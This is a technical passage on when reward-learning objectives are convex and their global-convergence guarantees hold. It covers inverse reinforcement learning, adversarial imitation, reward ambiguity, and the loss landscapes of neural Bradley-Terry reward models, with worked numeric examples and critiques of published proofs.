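So far L has been an average over everything the expert might do. With only n recordings, we can use the average log-likelihood of the recorded actions instead, but it need not be concave. The soft values no longer cancel, because the soft value of the recorded next state differs from the average soft value over possible next states. The leftover terms add some convex functions and subtract others. Zeng and colleagues note that the undiscounted likelihood is not concave for a data set from a founding paper of the econometric literature on such models.

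To fix this, they use the recordings only for the expert's return and compute the soft value from the true starting distribution and transition probabilities. This restores concavity, but it requires known dynamics or a simulator. That is a strong assumption for a patient or a car, but it is trivially met for a language model, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token.

Zeng and colleagues also give a number of recordings that brings L within ε of its value at the true parameters, with probability 1 − δ:

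n ≥ 2C² ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²),

where rewards lie between 0 and C. If the expert really is soft-optimal for some θ in the model, the shortfall in L equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's. An average divergence of 0.01, with C = 1 and 95% confidence, then takes about 74,000 recordings, whatever the discount factor.

The proof of this formula has a gap. Its error bound matches Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for a reward fixed in advance, but the proof also applies the bound to the fitted reward, which depends on the recordings. For linear rewards, bounding the weights θ closes the gap. The exact and approximate objectives differ only by the dot product of θ and the error in the average features, so the shortfall is at most the diameter of the weight set times the length of that error. This length is of order 1/((1 − γ)√n)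 for features of length at most 1.

### One policy step, one reward step

Earlier algorithms solved the planning problem again after every change to the reward. The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues uses a single loop, with one policy update for each reward update. In each round, it computes the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward and sets the new policy's action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those values. It then samples one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy, sums the discounted reward gradients along each, and moves θ by the step size α times the difference between the two sums.

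The formula for ∇L requires trajectories from the soft-optimal policy, and the algorithm only has a policy that lags behind it. If e_k is the largest error in the action values at round k, the proof shows that

e_k ≤ γ·e_(k−1) + 2L_Q‖θ_k − θ_(k−1)‖,

where L_Q is the fastest rate at which soft action values can change with θ. The policy closes part of the gap in each round, and every movement of the reward reopens it. The reward must therefore move slowly.

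The theorem assumes that the reward's gradient in θ has length at most L_r and is Lipschitz with constant L_g. It also assumes that the state distribution under every policy converges geometrically to a stationary one. The bound on the gradient limits both L_Q and the length of each reward step, which together keep the lag below about 4αL_r²/(1 − γ)³. With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 4 million times α, so guaranteeing a lag of at most 0.1 requires a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The Lipschitz condition makes L smooth, so a small gradient step cannot overshoot badly. In the 2024 version, the smoothness constant grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs, and Zeng and colleagues leave an analysis that avoids this to future work.

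With a step size proportional to 1/√K, the average squared gradient norm over K rounds falls like 1/√K, so halving the gradient norm takes about sixteen times as many rounds. This rate holds for both linear and nonlinear rewards. A vanishing gradient means a global maximum if the reward is linear, but otherwise the theorem guarantees only a stationary point and doesn't bound how far L there is below its maximum. Zeng and colleagues expect the global result to extend to very wide networks, which is the approach behind a later claim of global optimality for overparameterised rewards, discussed under linearisation.

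Even with a linear reward, the weights must be bounded to guarantee that an optimum exists. If the expert always chooses A, the log-likelihood L(θ) = θ − log(1 + exp(θ)) always increases with θ, so no finite θ maximizes it and the weights keep growing. The 2024 version confines the weights to a bounded set.

In practice the stationary points can be good. Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots using a single recording of an expert. On a one-legged hopper, the learned policy scored 3,122 against the expert's 3,593, while behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions, scored 20. This result does not follow from the convergence theorem, since a reward that is the same for every action could also be a stationary point.

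### Matching the whole distribution of returns

An expert may care about risk as well as the average return. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) therefore treats the reward for each state and action as random, and uses a neural network to output the parameters of its distribution. The reward loss penalises every quantile at which the learner's return exceeds the expert's. A further term keeps the reward distribution close to a prior. The policy step maximises a measure that weights bad outcomes more heavily, such as the average of the worst 5% of returns.

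Wu and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient norm of the reward loss falls like 1/√K, the same rate as before, which again leads only to a stationary point. A linear reward would not restore the global result here, because the quantile comparison is not convex even in the weights of a linear reward. Suppose the learner's return is θ₁ or −θ₁, and the expert's is θ₂ or −θ₂, each with equal probability. Without the prior term, the loss is half the absolute difference between |θ₁| and |θ₂|. It is 0 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), but 0.5 at their midpoint, (1, 0). A comparison of average returns would avoid this problem, because averages are linear in the weights.

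The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded and that a small change in the parameters changes them only slightly, even in the worst case. The Gaussian rewards in the experiments satisfy neither condition. They are unbounded, and a change in variance changes them by an unlimited amount in the far tails.

### Getting concavity from a regulariser

Generative adversarial imitation learning replaces the likelihood with a contest between reward and policy. The reward parameters maximise the difference between the expert's return and the learner's, and the policy minimises it:

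min over π, max over θ, of J(π_E, r_θ) − J(π, r_θ) − ψ(θ).

In *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) prove convergence to the global minimum over policies, even for nonlinear rewards, provided that the objective is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ for every policy. The objective is the expert's expected discounted return minus the learned policy's, minus a penalty on θ. Strong concavity means that each policy has exactly one worst-case reward, which gradient ascent finds quickly and which changes smoothly with the policy. If the policy is stored as a table, gradient domination then rules out stationary points that are not global minima over policies.

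Linear rewards satisfy Guan and colleagues' assumption only with a penalty, although they say that the assumption includes linear rewards. Without a penalty, the objective is linear in θ and has no curvature. A quadratic penalty ψ = (λ/2)‖θ‖² adds curvature λ, so any positive λ is enough.

For a nonlinear reward, the penalty must also outweigh the reward's own curvature. The two returns can each contribute up to L_g/(1 − γ) of curvature in the wrong direction, so strong concavity is guaranteed when

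λ ≥ μ + 2L_g/(1 − γ).

With L_g = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must exceed 200, so a weak penalty is not enough even if it is strongly convex.

The penalty also biases the answer. If the learner copied the expert exactly, the two returns would cancel and the objective could not exceed 0. A policy within ε of the global minimum therefore satisfies, for every θ,

J(π_E, r_θ) − J(π, r_θ) ≤ ψ(θ) + ε.

The gap under the true reward can be as large as the penalty on its parameters. If λ = 200 and the parameters lie within distance 10 of the origin, the penalty can reach 10,000. If the reward is also zero at the origin and its gradient has length at most 1, no reward exceeds 10 in absolute value, and no two policies can differ by more than 2,000 in return. The guarantee is then vacuous, because it allows a gap larger than any two policies could have. Within distance 1, the penalty can reach 100 and the largest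 possible difference is 200, so the guarantee is only slightly informative. To bring the bias down to 1% of the largest possible difference, the reward's gradient can change by only about 2% of its maximum length between the origin and the edge of the set, so this worst-case argument gives concavity with little bias only when the reward is already nearly linear.

A linear reward allows a small λ, which reduces the bias but requires more training samples. By the bound of Guan and colleagues, halving λ quadruples the number of samples each reward update needs to reach a given accuracy in θ.

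### Several rewards for the same behaviour

A global maximum of the likelihood is the best explanation of the recordings, but other rewards may explain them equally well. Choose any number h(s) for each state and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

Substituting r′ into the equations for soft values lowers every action value in state s by h(s). The differences between action values don't change, so neither does the soft-optimal policy. A problem with 1,000 states has 1,000 directions in which the reward values can change without affecting behaviour. If the features can express such a change, the likelihood is flat along it, which is consistent with concavity.

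These differences matter once the environment changes. Suppose an expert can go through either of two doors and usually picks the left one, which leads to room X. One reward gives 1 for choosing the left door. Another gives nothing for the door and 1/γ for being in room X. If the rooms are otherwise alike, both rewards predict that the expert goes left 73% of the time, so no number of recordings from this building could distinguish them. If the rooms are then swapped, the door reward still predicts that the expert goes left 73% of the time, but the room reward predicts that the expert goes right 73% of the time.

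Zeng and colleagues make the reward unique by assuming that the true reward of one reference action is known in every state. Then h must equal γ times its expected next value in every state, which is true only of h = 0. The weights are still unique only if no feature is a linear combination of the others. Without a reference action, their guarantee covers the policy but not the reward parameters.

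The scale of the reward also depends on the model's assumption that entropy has a weight of 1. If the true weight were 2, the expert who picks A three times in four would have a reward gap of 2.20 instead of 1.10.

A strongly convex penalty makes the fitted reward unique by favouring small parameters, but parameter size is not evidence of what the expert wants. The adversarial method is the most extreme case. Once the learner matches the expert, their returns cancel for every reward, leaving only −ψ(θ) to maximise. With the quadratic penalty, the solution is θ = 0, so a reward parameterised to vanish at θ = 0 ends up zero everywhere. The method can therefore reach the globally optimal policy while its final reward contains no information about the expert's reward.

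Restricting the reward to depend only on the state removes some of the ambiguity, such as the door reward in the example. But it gives the wrong answer if the expert cares about the action. Zeng and colleagues tested such a reward by learning it on one simulated four-legged robot and using it to train another with a disabled body. The new policy scored 188, compared with 320 for a policy trained on the true reward. Two competing methods scored 130 and 156, and a third scored about −1.

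## How a neural reward breaks the assumptions

Most of the global guarantees described so far need a reward that is linear in its weights, but reward models for language are rarely linear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a small linear head added to a language model turns the model's final hidden state into a score. Training only the head keeps the loss convex, as explained earlier, but training the language model as well makes the features depend on the weights.

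The smallest network with this structure has two weights and computes the reward r(x) = a·w·x, where w maps the input x to a hidden state w·x and a is the head. This is the two-weight reward from earlier sections, with a in place of u.

### Two weights and one comparison

Suppose responses A and B differ by 1 in x and the true reward gap is 1, so labellers prefer A with probability p = sigmoid(1) = 0.731. The model's reward gap is a·w, and its expected loss is

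f(a, w) = log(1 + exp(a·w)) − p·a·w.

By the chain rule,

∇f(a, w) = (sigmoid(a·w) − p) · (w, a).

One-point convexity towards (1, 1) concerns the inner product of this gradient with (a − 1, w − 1), which works out as

(sigmoid(a·w) − p) · (2a·w − a − w).

| Point (a, w) | Gap a·w | Loss | Gradient | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.582 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.582 | (0, 0) | 0 |
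| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.693 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0.582 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.643 | (−0.084, −0.084) | +0.084 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.643 | (0.084, 0.084) | −0.253 |

As in the earlier version of this example, convexity fails at the origin, the midpoint of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It still fails if both weights must be positive. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both minimise the loss, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the gap is 1.56 and the loss rises to 0.611.

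The origin is a saddle point. The curvature at the origin is −0.231 along the line a = w, so the loss falls in both directions from it, and +0.231 along a = −w. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the origin only if it starts exactly on the line a = −w.

Every point with a·w = 1 is a minimiser, which rules out strong one-point convexity. At (2, 0.5), for example, the gradient is zero, but the strong form requires an inner product of at least 1.25c because the squared distance to (1, 1) is 1.25. The plain form holds at (0.5, 0.5), where the inner product is (−0.169) × (0.5 − 1) = +0.084. It fails at (−0.5, −0.5), where the inner product is (−0.169) × (0.5 + 1) = −0.253. From there, gradient descent moves toward (−1, −1), which gives exactly the right reward but is further from the proof's target, (1, 1).

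Staying close to (1, 1) is not enough either. At (1.1, 0.913) the gap is 1.004, slightly too large, while 2a·w − a − w is −0.004, so the inner product is negative. Every ball around (1, 1) contains similar points, because the curve of minimisers passes through its centre. It does help to constrain the weights so that they cannot move along the curve. If a is fixed at 1, the reward is linear again. If the two weights must be equal, the loss as a function of w is strongly one-point convex towards 1 for w ≥ 0.5, with c about 0.33, but the reward can never have a negative slope.

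The PL condition needs no such repair. The squared length of the gradient is (sigmoid(a·w) − p)² · (a² + w²), and the logistic loss has curvature of at least 0.0066 while gaps stay below 5. The condition therefore holds with μ = 0.0066 times the smallest value of a² + w² in the region, which is positive if the region stays away from the origin.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) prove in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that, for a network with only linear layers, every stationary point of the loss is a global minimum or a saddle if two conditions hold. First, the hidden layers must be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output, which is true of any reward network because a reward has a single output. Second, the loss, as a function of the product of all the weight matrices, must have no stationary points other than global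 minima, which is true of the Bradley-Terry loss because it is convex in that product.

Depth can still make a saddle slow to escape. In a chain of ten weights, all equal to 0.1, the slope of the loss in each weight is about 0.231 × 10⁻⁹, because the product of the other nine weights is a factor in it. Gradient descent with step size 1 would need about 54 million steps to escape.

### Many copies of one reward

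Practical networks apply a nonlinear activation function between layers, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This leaves fewer ways to change the weights without changing the reward, but some remain. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them.

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of 10 units therefore has 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and a layer of 100 has about 10¹⁵⁸. With the activation function tanh, flipping the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also preserves the output, as with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) above. ReLU units allow rescaling instead. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the rule for a unit with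 incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight a: for any α > 0, the weights (αw, αb, a/α) produce the same output. The earlier move from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) is the case α = 2.

Swaps alone are enough to destroy convexity. Suppose that responses are short, medium or long, with x = 0, 1 or 2, and that the true reward is 1 for medium and 0 for the others. Three quarters of the comparisons are between medium and short, and one quarter between medium and long. The network

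r(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 4·ReLU(x − 1.5)

gives rewards of 1, 2 and 1, which are right up to a constant, so its loss is 0.582. Swapping its two units gives a second minimiser. Halfway between the two settings, both units have incoming weight 1, bias −0.25 and outgoing weight −1.5, and the rewards are 0, −2.25 and −5.25. The loss is now 1.52, far worse than the 0.693 from giving every response the same reward.

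Rescaling causes a different problem by making the loss exactly flat in some directions. At (1, 1) in the two-weight example, the curvature is 0.393 along the diagonal and zero along the curve of minimisers. A ReLU network has at least one such flat direction for every hidden unit in use, so its loss is not strongly convex at any minimiser, even locally. Transformers have many more. Zhao and colleagues explain that, in each attention head, any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the query and key weights without changing the output, and likewise between the value and output weights. This gives 2 × 128² = 32,768 flat directions for a head of dimension 128, and about 34 million for a model with 32 layers of 32 such heads.

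*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any local analysis in the ordinary parameter space includes these flat directions, and argues for first merging all parameter settings that compute the same function into a single point. For the two-weight reward, that means using the product a·w as the coordinate, and the loss is convex in a·w.

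There is some evidence that the loss also becomes closer to convex as networks get larger. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes a hypothesis that once the hidden units of two trained networks are put in matching order, the loss stays low on the straight line between them. Zhao and colleagues report an experiment in which removing permutations and rescalings brought trained networks closer to being connected in this way, and made the loss fall more steadily between the starting weights and the trained ones. This suggests that much of the non-convexity comes from equivalent versions of the same network, though it doesn't rule out other sources.

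In ReLU networks, two parameter settings can compute the same function even when no swap of units or rescaling of weights turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit ReLU(w·x + b) with w = 0, which outputs zero for both b = 0 and b = −1.

### Local minima with the wrong reward

The three-length example also has a local minimum that is not a copy of anything useful. Take the same two-unit network, but with weights

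r(x) = 0.47·ReLU(x + 1) + 0·ReLU(x + 1).

Both units receive positive inputs for all three lengths, and small changes to the weights keep those inputs positive, so every nearby network is a linear reward on this data. The best linear reward has a slope of about 0.47, because three quarters of the comparisons favour the longer response. Its loss is 0.666, and no small change to the weights can reduce it. The network is therefore at a local minimum, although other weights would give a loss of 0.582. Optimisation theorists call such a minimum spurious. At this minimum, the network assigns the highest reward to long responses, which labellers like less than medium ones.

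This construction adapts a proof by Yun and colleagues. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two ReLU-like units, a single output and squared loss. If no two data points coincide and no linear model fits the data perfectly, the loss has infinitely many local minima that do no better than the best linear model. This holds even if the activation's slope is 1 on one side of zero and 1.001 on the other. For smooth activations such as tanh, they give only a counterexample with three data points, which the network can fit perfectly but where the loss also has a local minimum of 1/3.

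He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, extend the theorem to any depth, any piecewise linear activation, and a class of losses that includes cross-entropy. The extended theorem again requires distinct data that no linear model can fit. It also requires every hidden layer to be wider than the output, which for a reward means at least two units, and the activation to have a kink where the slopes on the two sides don't add up to zero, as ReLU does. These theorems assume that each input has its own label, whereas reward training labels pairs, so they don't apply to it as stated. The three-length example shows that the same mechanism operates in reward training.

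An even simpler kind of bad local minimum can occur with any data set. If every unit in a hidden layer receives a negative input for every response, the network outputs a constant, and small changes to its weights leave the output constant across responses. The Bradley-Terry loss is then 0.693 with zero gradient. In *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) prove a corresponding result for classification with a smooth version of the hinge loss. They show that, for any data set, a ReLU network has a local minimum that misclassifies at least as many examples as the smaller class contains. Adding units does not remove this minimum, because the extra units can be inactive too.

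These theorems prove that bad minima exist, but not that training ends in them. There is even a path out of the bad minimum in the three-length example. The second unit has outgoing weight zero, so its bias can move from 1 to −1.5 without changing the reward, and from there a negative outgoing weight lowers the loss. But the gradient is zero along the first part of that path, so plain gradient descent will not find it.

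Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often training gets stuck in a setting that ought to be easy. The target was a sum of k ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors, and the learner had the same form. The inputs were Gaussian, and the loss was the expected squared error, so there was no sampling noise. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each size and used verified arithmetic to confirm that the end points lay next to true local minima. The share of runs that got stuck was 0.3% with 6 units, 34.6% with 10, and 94% with 20. The loss has positive curvature in every direction at these minima, so gradient descent has no flat direction along which to escape.

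When the learner had one more unit than the target, fewer runs got stuck, though 49.1% still did for a learner with 20 units. With two or more extra units, Safran and Shamir found no bad minima at the sizes they tried, up to 20. The bad minima also had low loss, averaging between 0.02 and 0.033 when the learner and the target had the same number of units. For orthogonal targets of this kind, that means an error of about 2.4% of the target's variance at 6 units and about 1% at 20. A reward model with that accuracy might be good enough, but it might not, because training a policy against it favors responses whose reward is too high.

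### Features that move

For a linear reward, the feature differences d in the comparisons are fixed, so the norm that error bounds use to measure distance is fixed too. In that norm, the squared length of a weight change v is the average of (v·d)² over the comparisons.

In a network, the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the weights replaces d. For the two-weight reward, this gradient is (w, a). At (1, 1) it is (1, 1), at (2, 0.5) it is (0.5, 2), and at the origin it is zero. The same comparison therefore covers different directions, and by different amounts, as the weights change during training.

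A norm computed at one point can assign length zero to a move that changes the reward. The norm computed at (1, 1) gives the move from there to (1.5, 0.5) length zero, because the change (0.5, −0.5) is perpendicular to (1, 1). But the reward gap falls from 1 to 0.75. For a linear reward, a change to which the norm assigns length zero never alters the gap in any recorded comparison.

Moving features also alter the speed of learning. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, derives how a network's output changes when gradient descent takes very small steps. The change at one input depends on the loss at every training input, weighted by the inner product of the two gradients. Theorists call this table of inner products the tangent kernel. For one comparison in the two-weight example it is a single number, a² + w², and the gap changes at the rate

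(p − sigmoid(a·w)) · (a² + w²).

The kernel is 0.02 at (0.1, 0.1) and 2 at (1, 1), so the same prediction error moves the gap a hundred times faster at the second point. Golikov notes that the kernels of realistic networks change during training and become fixed only in the limit of infinite width, with a suitable scaling of the weights. Analyses of very wide networks start from that limit.

### What depth does to the constants

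Bounding the features and weights keeps the logistic loss curved, but in a deep network the same bound on each weight gives a much weaker guarantee.

Consider a chain of L weights, r(x) = w₁·w₂·…·w_L·x, each at most B in absolute value, and a comparison with a feature gap of 1. The reward gap can reach B^L. The derivative with respect to one weight is the product of the others, so it can reach B^(L−1), and the Lipschitz constant in all the parameters together is √L·B^(L−1). The smallest curvature of the logistic loss on the permitted range is sigmoid(B^L)·(1 − sigmoid(B^L)), or roughly exp(−B^L). With B = 2:

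| Weights in chain | Largest reward gap | Lipschitz constant | Smallest logistic curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.9 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 32 | 36 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,619 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ |

The last figure is too small to store as an ordinary floating-point number. A linear reward with ten weights, each at most 2, and a feature difference of length 1 has gaps of at most 6.3 and a curvature of at least 0.0018. Dividing an error bound by the curvature therefore multiplies it by at most about 560 for the linear reward, and by 5 × 10⁴⁴⁴ for the chain. The large Lipschitz constant also leads to very small steps. By a worst-case estimate, the smoothness constant of the chain's loss can be as high as 660,000, so in a proof that sets the step size to one over that constant, the steps are only 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

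The same growth rates apply to a network of L matrices if B limits how much each matrix can stretch a vector and the activation is ReLU. But these rates describe the worst network that the bounds allow, and a trained network may be far from that worst case. Golikov shows how the choice of starting weights controls the typical scale. If each weight in a ReLU layer with n inputs has a variance of 2/n, the average squared size of the hidden values stays the same from layer to layer. Doubling that variance multiplies the average squared size by 1,024 over ten layers.

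A tighter bound helps a great deal if the trained weights stay within it. Limiting each of the ten weights to 1.175 keeps the reward gap below about 5, which brings the curvature back to 0.0066. Another option is to bound the reward directly in the proof. Neither limit restores strong convexity in the weights, because the loss remains flat along the rescaling directions however curved it is in the reward gap.

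Leaving the weights unbounded is even worse. Many data sets record only one judgment per pair. If a network can rank every recorded pair correctly, no finite weights minimise its loss, as with the expert who always chose A. Liang and colleagues prove for classification that, under the logistic loss, a network with no training errors is never at a stationary point. The same argument works for comparisons, because multiplying the head's weights by 1.01 raises the predicted probability of every recorded choice.

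Training slows down as the gap between the two rewards in a comparison grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that each comparison's contribution to the gradient carries a factor of 1 − sigmoid(gap), which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Gaps grow faster in a deep network, where increasing each of ten weights in a chain by 10% multiplies the gap by 2.6.

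### Harmless and harmful failures

Two settings of the weights are interchangeable for training a policy if they give the same reward gap between any two responses to the same prompt. Swapped, sign-flipped and rescaled copies all meet this condition. So do settings whose rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because that amount cancels out of both the KL-regularised policy and the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

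When convexity fails only because different weight settings encode the same reward, the proof is invalid but the result is unharmed. For example, the weight settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2.8 apart and encode the same reward. A useful theorem would therefore bound the error in the reward gaps, rather than the distance from the fitted weights to one true setting.

The local minimum in the three-length example fails the test. Suppose the reference policy writes short, medium and long responses equally often, and β = 1. Under the true reward, the optimal policy writes medium responses 58% of the time. Under the reward at the local minimum, the optimal policy writes long responses 50% of the time and medium ones only 31%. Since only medium responses earn true reward, this policy is slightly worse than the reference policy, which writes them 33% of the time.

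Engineers could not detect this trap from the training loss alone. A loss of 0.666 is also the best any model could achieve if labellers chose the better answer only 62% of the time, and nobody knows the true rate of disagreement in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of comparison would expose this trap, because the model ranks medium against long the wrong way round.

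The saddle at the origin also encodes a wrong reward, since it gives every response the same score. It is mostly harmless because almost any disturbance sends training away from it, although escaping can take a long time in a deep chain.

A network can also reach the global minimum and still have a harmful reward. Adding a third unit, 5·ReLU(x − 2), to the correct three-length network leaves the rewards for short, medium and long responses unchanged, so the loss stays at 0.582. But it raises the reward for a very long response, with x = 3, from −2 to 3, which is the highest of all. Comparisons held back from the same data set cannot distinguish the two networks either. Zhao and colleagues define a related kind of symmetry, which preserves the expected loss on one distribution of data but not necessarily on others.

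Convexity would not have prevented this. A linear reward has the same problem in any direction that the comparisons don't cover, and it can also fit the covered directions well for the wrong reasons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) considers a neural reward model that exploits surface cues that do predict the chosen response in its training data. It proposes reweighting the training pairs and retraining. This changes which reward minimises the loss, whereas a better optimiser would only reach the original minimum more reliably.

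## Wide networks and light fine-tuning: approximate convexity by linearisation

Over a short enough distance, any smooth function is close to linear. If training barely moves a network's weights, the reward is nearly linear in them and the Bradley-Terry loss is nearly convex. Linearisation replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

r₀(x; θ) = r(x; θ₀) + ∇r(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

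The gradient ∇r(x; θ₀) is a fixed vector for each response, so r₀ is a linear reward with that vector as its features, plus a fixed offset. A very wide network can change its output substantially while each weight moves very little, and fine-tuning a pretrained model may also need only small weight changes. The theory is much more developed for wide networks than for fine-tuning.

### Why few neurons switch in a wide network

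Take a reward with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. (In this section m is the width, not a curvature.)

r(x; θ) = (1/√m) · Σ b_j · ReLU(θ_j·x)

Each b_j is +1 or −1, drawn at random and then fixed. Training adjusts only the vectors θ_j, which start with random Gaussian entries and a length of about 1. The input x has length 1 and d coordinates.

A ReLU neuron is linear in its weights as long as it stays on or stays off. The linearisation error therefore comes only from neurons that have switched, meaning that θ_j·x has changed sign since the start of training. A neuron switches only if θ_j·x changes by more than its initial distance from zero, and the size of that change also limits the neuron's error.

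Suppose training keeps the weight vector within radius B of its starting point, and every neuron moves by the same amount, B/√m. The starting values of θ_j·x have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the share of neurons that could switch is about 0.8·√d·B/√m. With d = 10 and B = 1, this is 31% of the neurons in a network of width 64 but 2.5% at width 10,000. Each neuron that switches adds an error of at most B/m, so the total error is at most 0.31 at width 64 and 0.025 at width 10,000. The reward can change by as much as 1 within the same radius, so the wider network can still learn while staying almost linear.

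Real training moves some neurons further than others. A neuron that moves twice as far is twice as likely to switch and can cause twice the error if it does, so its expected error grows with the square of the distance it moves. These squared distances add up to at most B². If the inputs are well spread out, the average error over inputs is therefore at most cB²/√m, with c about 2.5 when d = 10. The error on a single input can be larger, because the movement could be concentrated on the neurons closest to switching. In that worst case, the error falls only like m^(−1/6).

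Approximate convexity compares any two points θ and θ′ in the ball, and counting switches between them gives an average error of at most 4cB²/√m per response. The logistic loss is convex in the reward gap and its slope never exceeds 1, so the Bradley-Terry loss is approximately convex with ε at most 8cB²/√m, because the errors for the two responses in a pair add. This bound is informative only below 0.69, which requires more than about 840 neurons when B = 1. For reward gaps to reach 5, B must be about 2.5, which raises the required width to about 33,000 because the width grows as B⁴.

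The tangent kernel, the table of inner products between gradients, stays fixed during training only in the limit of infinite width. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the derivation's other assumptions: independent random starting weights, a particular output scaling, an infinitesimal learning rate, and weights that stay close to their starting values.

Even after linearisation, the loss is not strongly convex, because when a network has more weights than comparisons, the weights can move in some directions without changing any reward gap in the training data. For squared loss, the linearised problem does satisfy the PL condition, with μ equal to the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on the training data.

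### An algorithm for demonstrations

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, use linearisation to claim a global optimum for neural rewards learned from demonstrations. They start from the maximum-likelihood method described earlier, which was guaranteed to reach only a stationary point for neural rewards. One two-layer ReLU network represents the reward and another, with weights W, represents the soft action values. Both have the form above, except that they divide the output by m instead of √m.

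Their single-loop algorithm uses the same policy step and the same step on the reward weights θ as the earlier one, but computes the action values differently. Each round takes one gradient-like step on W to make the action values more consistent with the current reward. If W is then more than B from its initial value, the algorithm moves it back within that distance. It computes the action values from the average of W over the rounds so far.

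The analysis assumes finitely many actions and inputs of length 1. It also assumes that the state distribution under any policy converges geometrically to a stationary one, and that inputs do not cluster near any neuron's switching boundary. Finally, it limits how much a state's soft value can change when the action values change, so that repeated updates of these values converge. None of these assumptions bounds the reward weights.

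With K rounds, the theorem gives an average error in the policy's log-probabilities and an average squared gradient of the likelihood that are both of order K^(−1/8), plus terms that shrink with the width m, the slowest like m^(−1/4). Ignoring the width terms, halving either quantity takes 256 times as many rounds, and halving the gradient norm itself takes about 65,000 times as many. Making m^(−1/4) as small as 0.01 takes 100 million neurons. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a nested version with a rate of K^(−1/4), but its rounds get longer as training proceeds. It makes about K²/2 updates to the action values in total, so both versions have the same rate per update.

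The published proof of the K^(−1/8) rate for the single-loop version contains an error, so it does not establish the rate. Where the proof needs to bound the reduction in squared distance between W and its current target, it uses the squared length of the update step instead. These quantities can differ: a step from 2 to 1 towards a target at 0 reduces the squared distance by 3, but the step's squared length is 1. A correct proof would also have to account for the target moving whenever the reward changes, which normally requires the reward to change more slowly than the action values. The step sizes behind the K^(−1/8) rate are of order K^(−1/8) for the reward and K^(−3/4) for the action values, so the reward changes faster.

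### From a stationary point to a global optimum

The argument for global optimality is separate from the rate. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as a function of both the reward weights and a policy:

L(θ, π) = expert's return − (π's return + π's entropy), with both returns measured by the reward r(·; θ).

For a given θ, the soft-optimal policy π_θ has the most reward plus entropy, so it minimises L(θ, π). This minimum is the likelihood objective L(θ). Their concavity theorem then states that, for any policy π and any two settings θ and θ′ of the weights,

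L(θ′, π) − L(θ, π) ≤ ∇L(θ, π)·(θ′ − θ) + O(m^(−1/2)),

where the gradient is taken in θ and the last term is at most a constant times 1/√m.

Now let θ̃ be a stationary point of L(θ). The gradient of L(θ, π_θ̃) in θ is also zero there, so the theorem applied to π_θ̃ gives, for every θ′,

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ′, π_θ̃) ≤ L(θ̃, π_θ̃) + O(m^(−1/2)) = L(θ̃) + O(m^(−1/2)).

The inequality on the left holds because L(θ′) is a minimum over policies, so no other reward can improve on θ̃ by more than the error term. If the gradient is small but not zero, with norm g, the gap is at most gD plus the error, as for any approximately convex loss on a set of diameter D. The argument is sound and neatly gets around the problem's two-level structure, but it depends entirely on the concavity theorem.

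### Testing the concavity theorem

The theorem cannot hold for all weights. Doubling every weight in the hidden layer doubles a ReLU network's reward and leaves its gradient unchanged, so it also doubles any violation of concavity.

To construct an explicit violation, let x be the input that the expert always chooses, and let π visit only inputs perpendicular to x. Give one neuron with b = +1 the weights −k·x in θ and +k·x in θ′, and keep everything else the same. In θ this neuron is off at x, so the gradient predicts no change in the objective. But moving to θ′ raises the expert's reward by k/m at every step and leaves π's reward unchanged. With width m = 10,000, the violation is 1 per step for k = 10,000 and 100 per step for k = 1 million, so no bound that depends only on width can be right.

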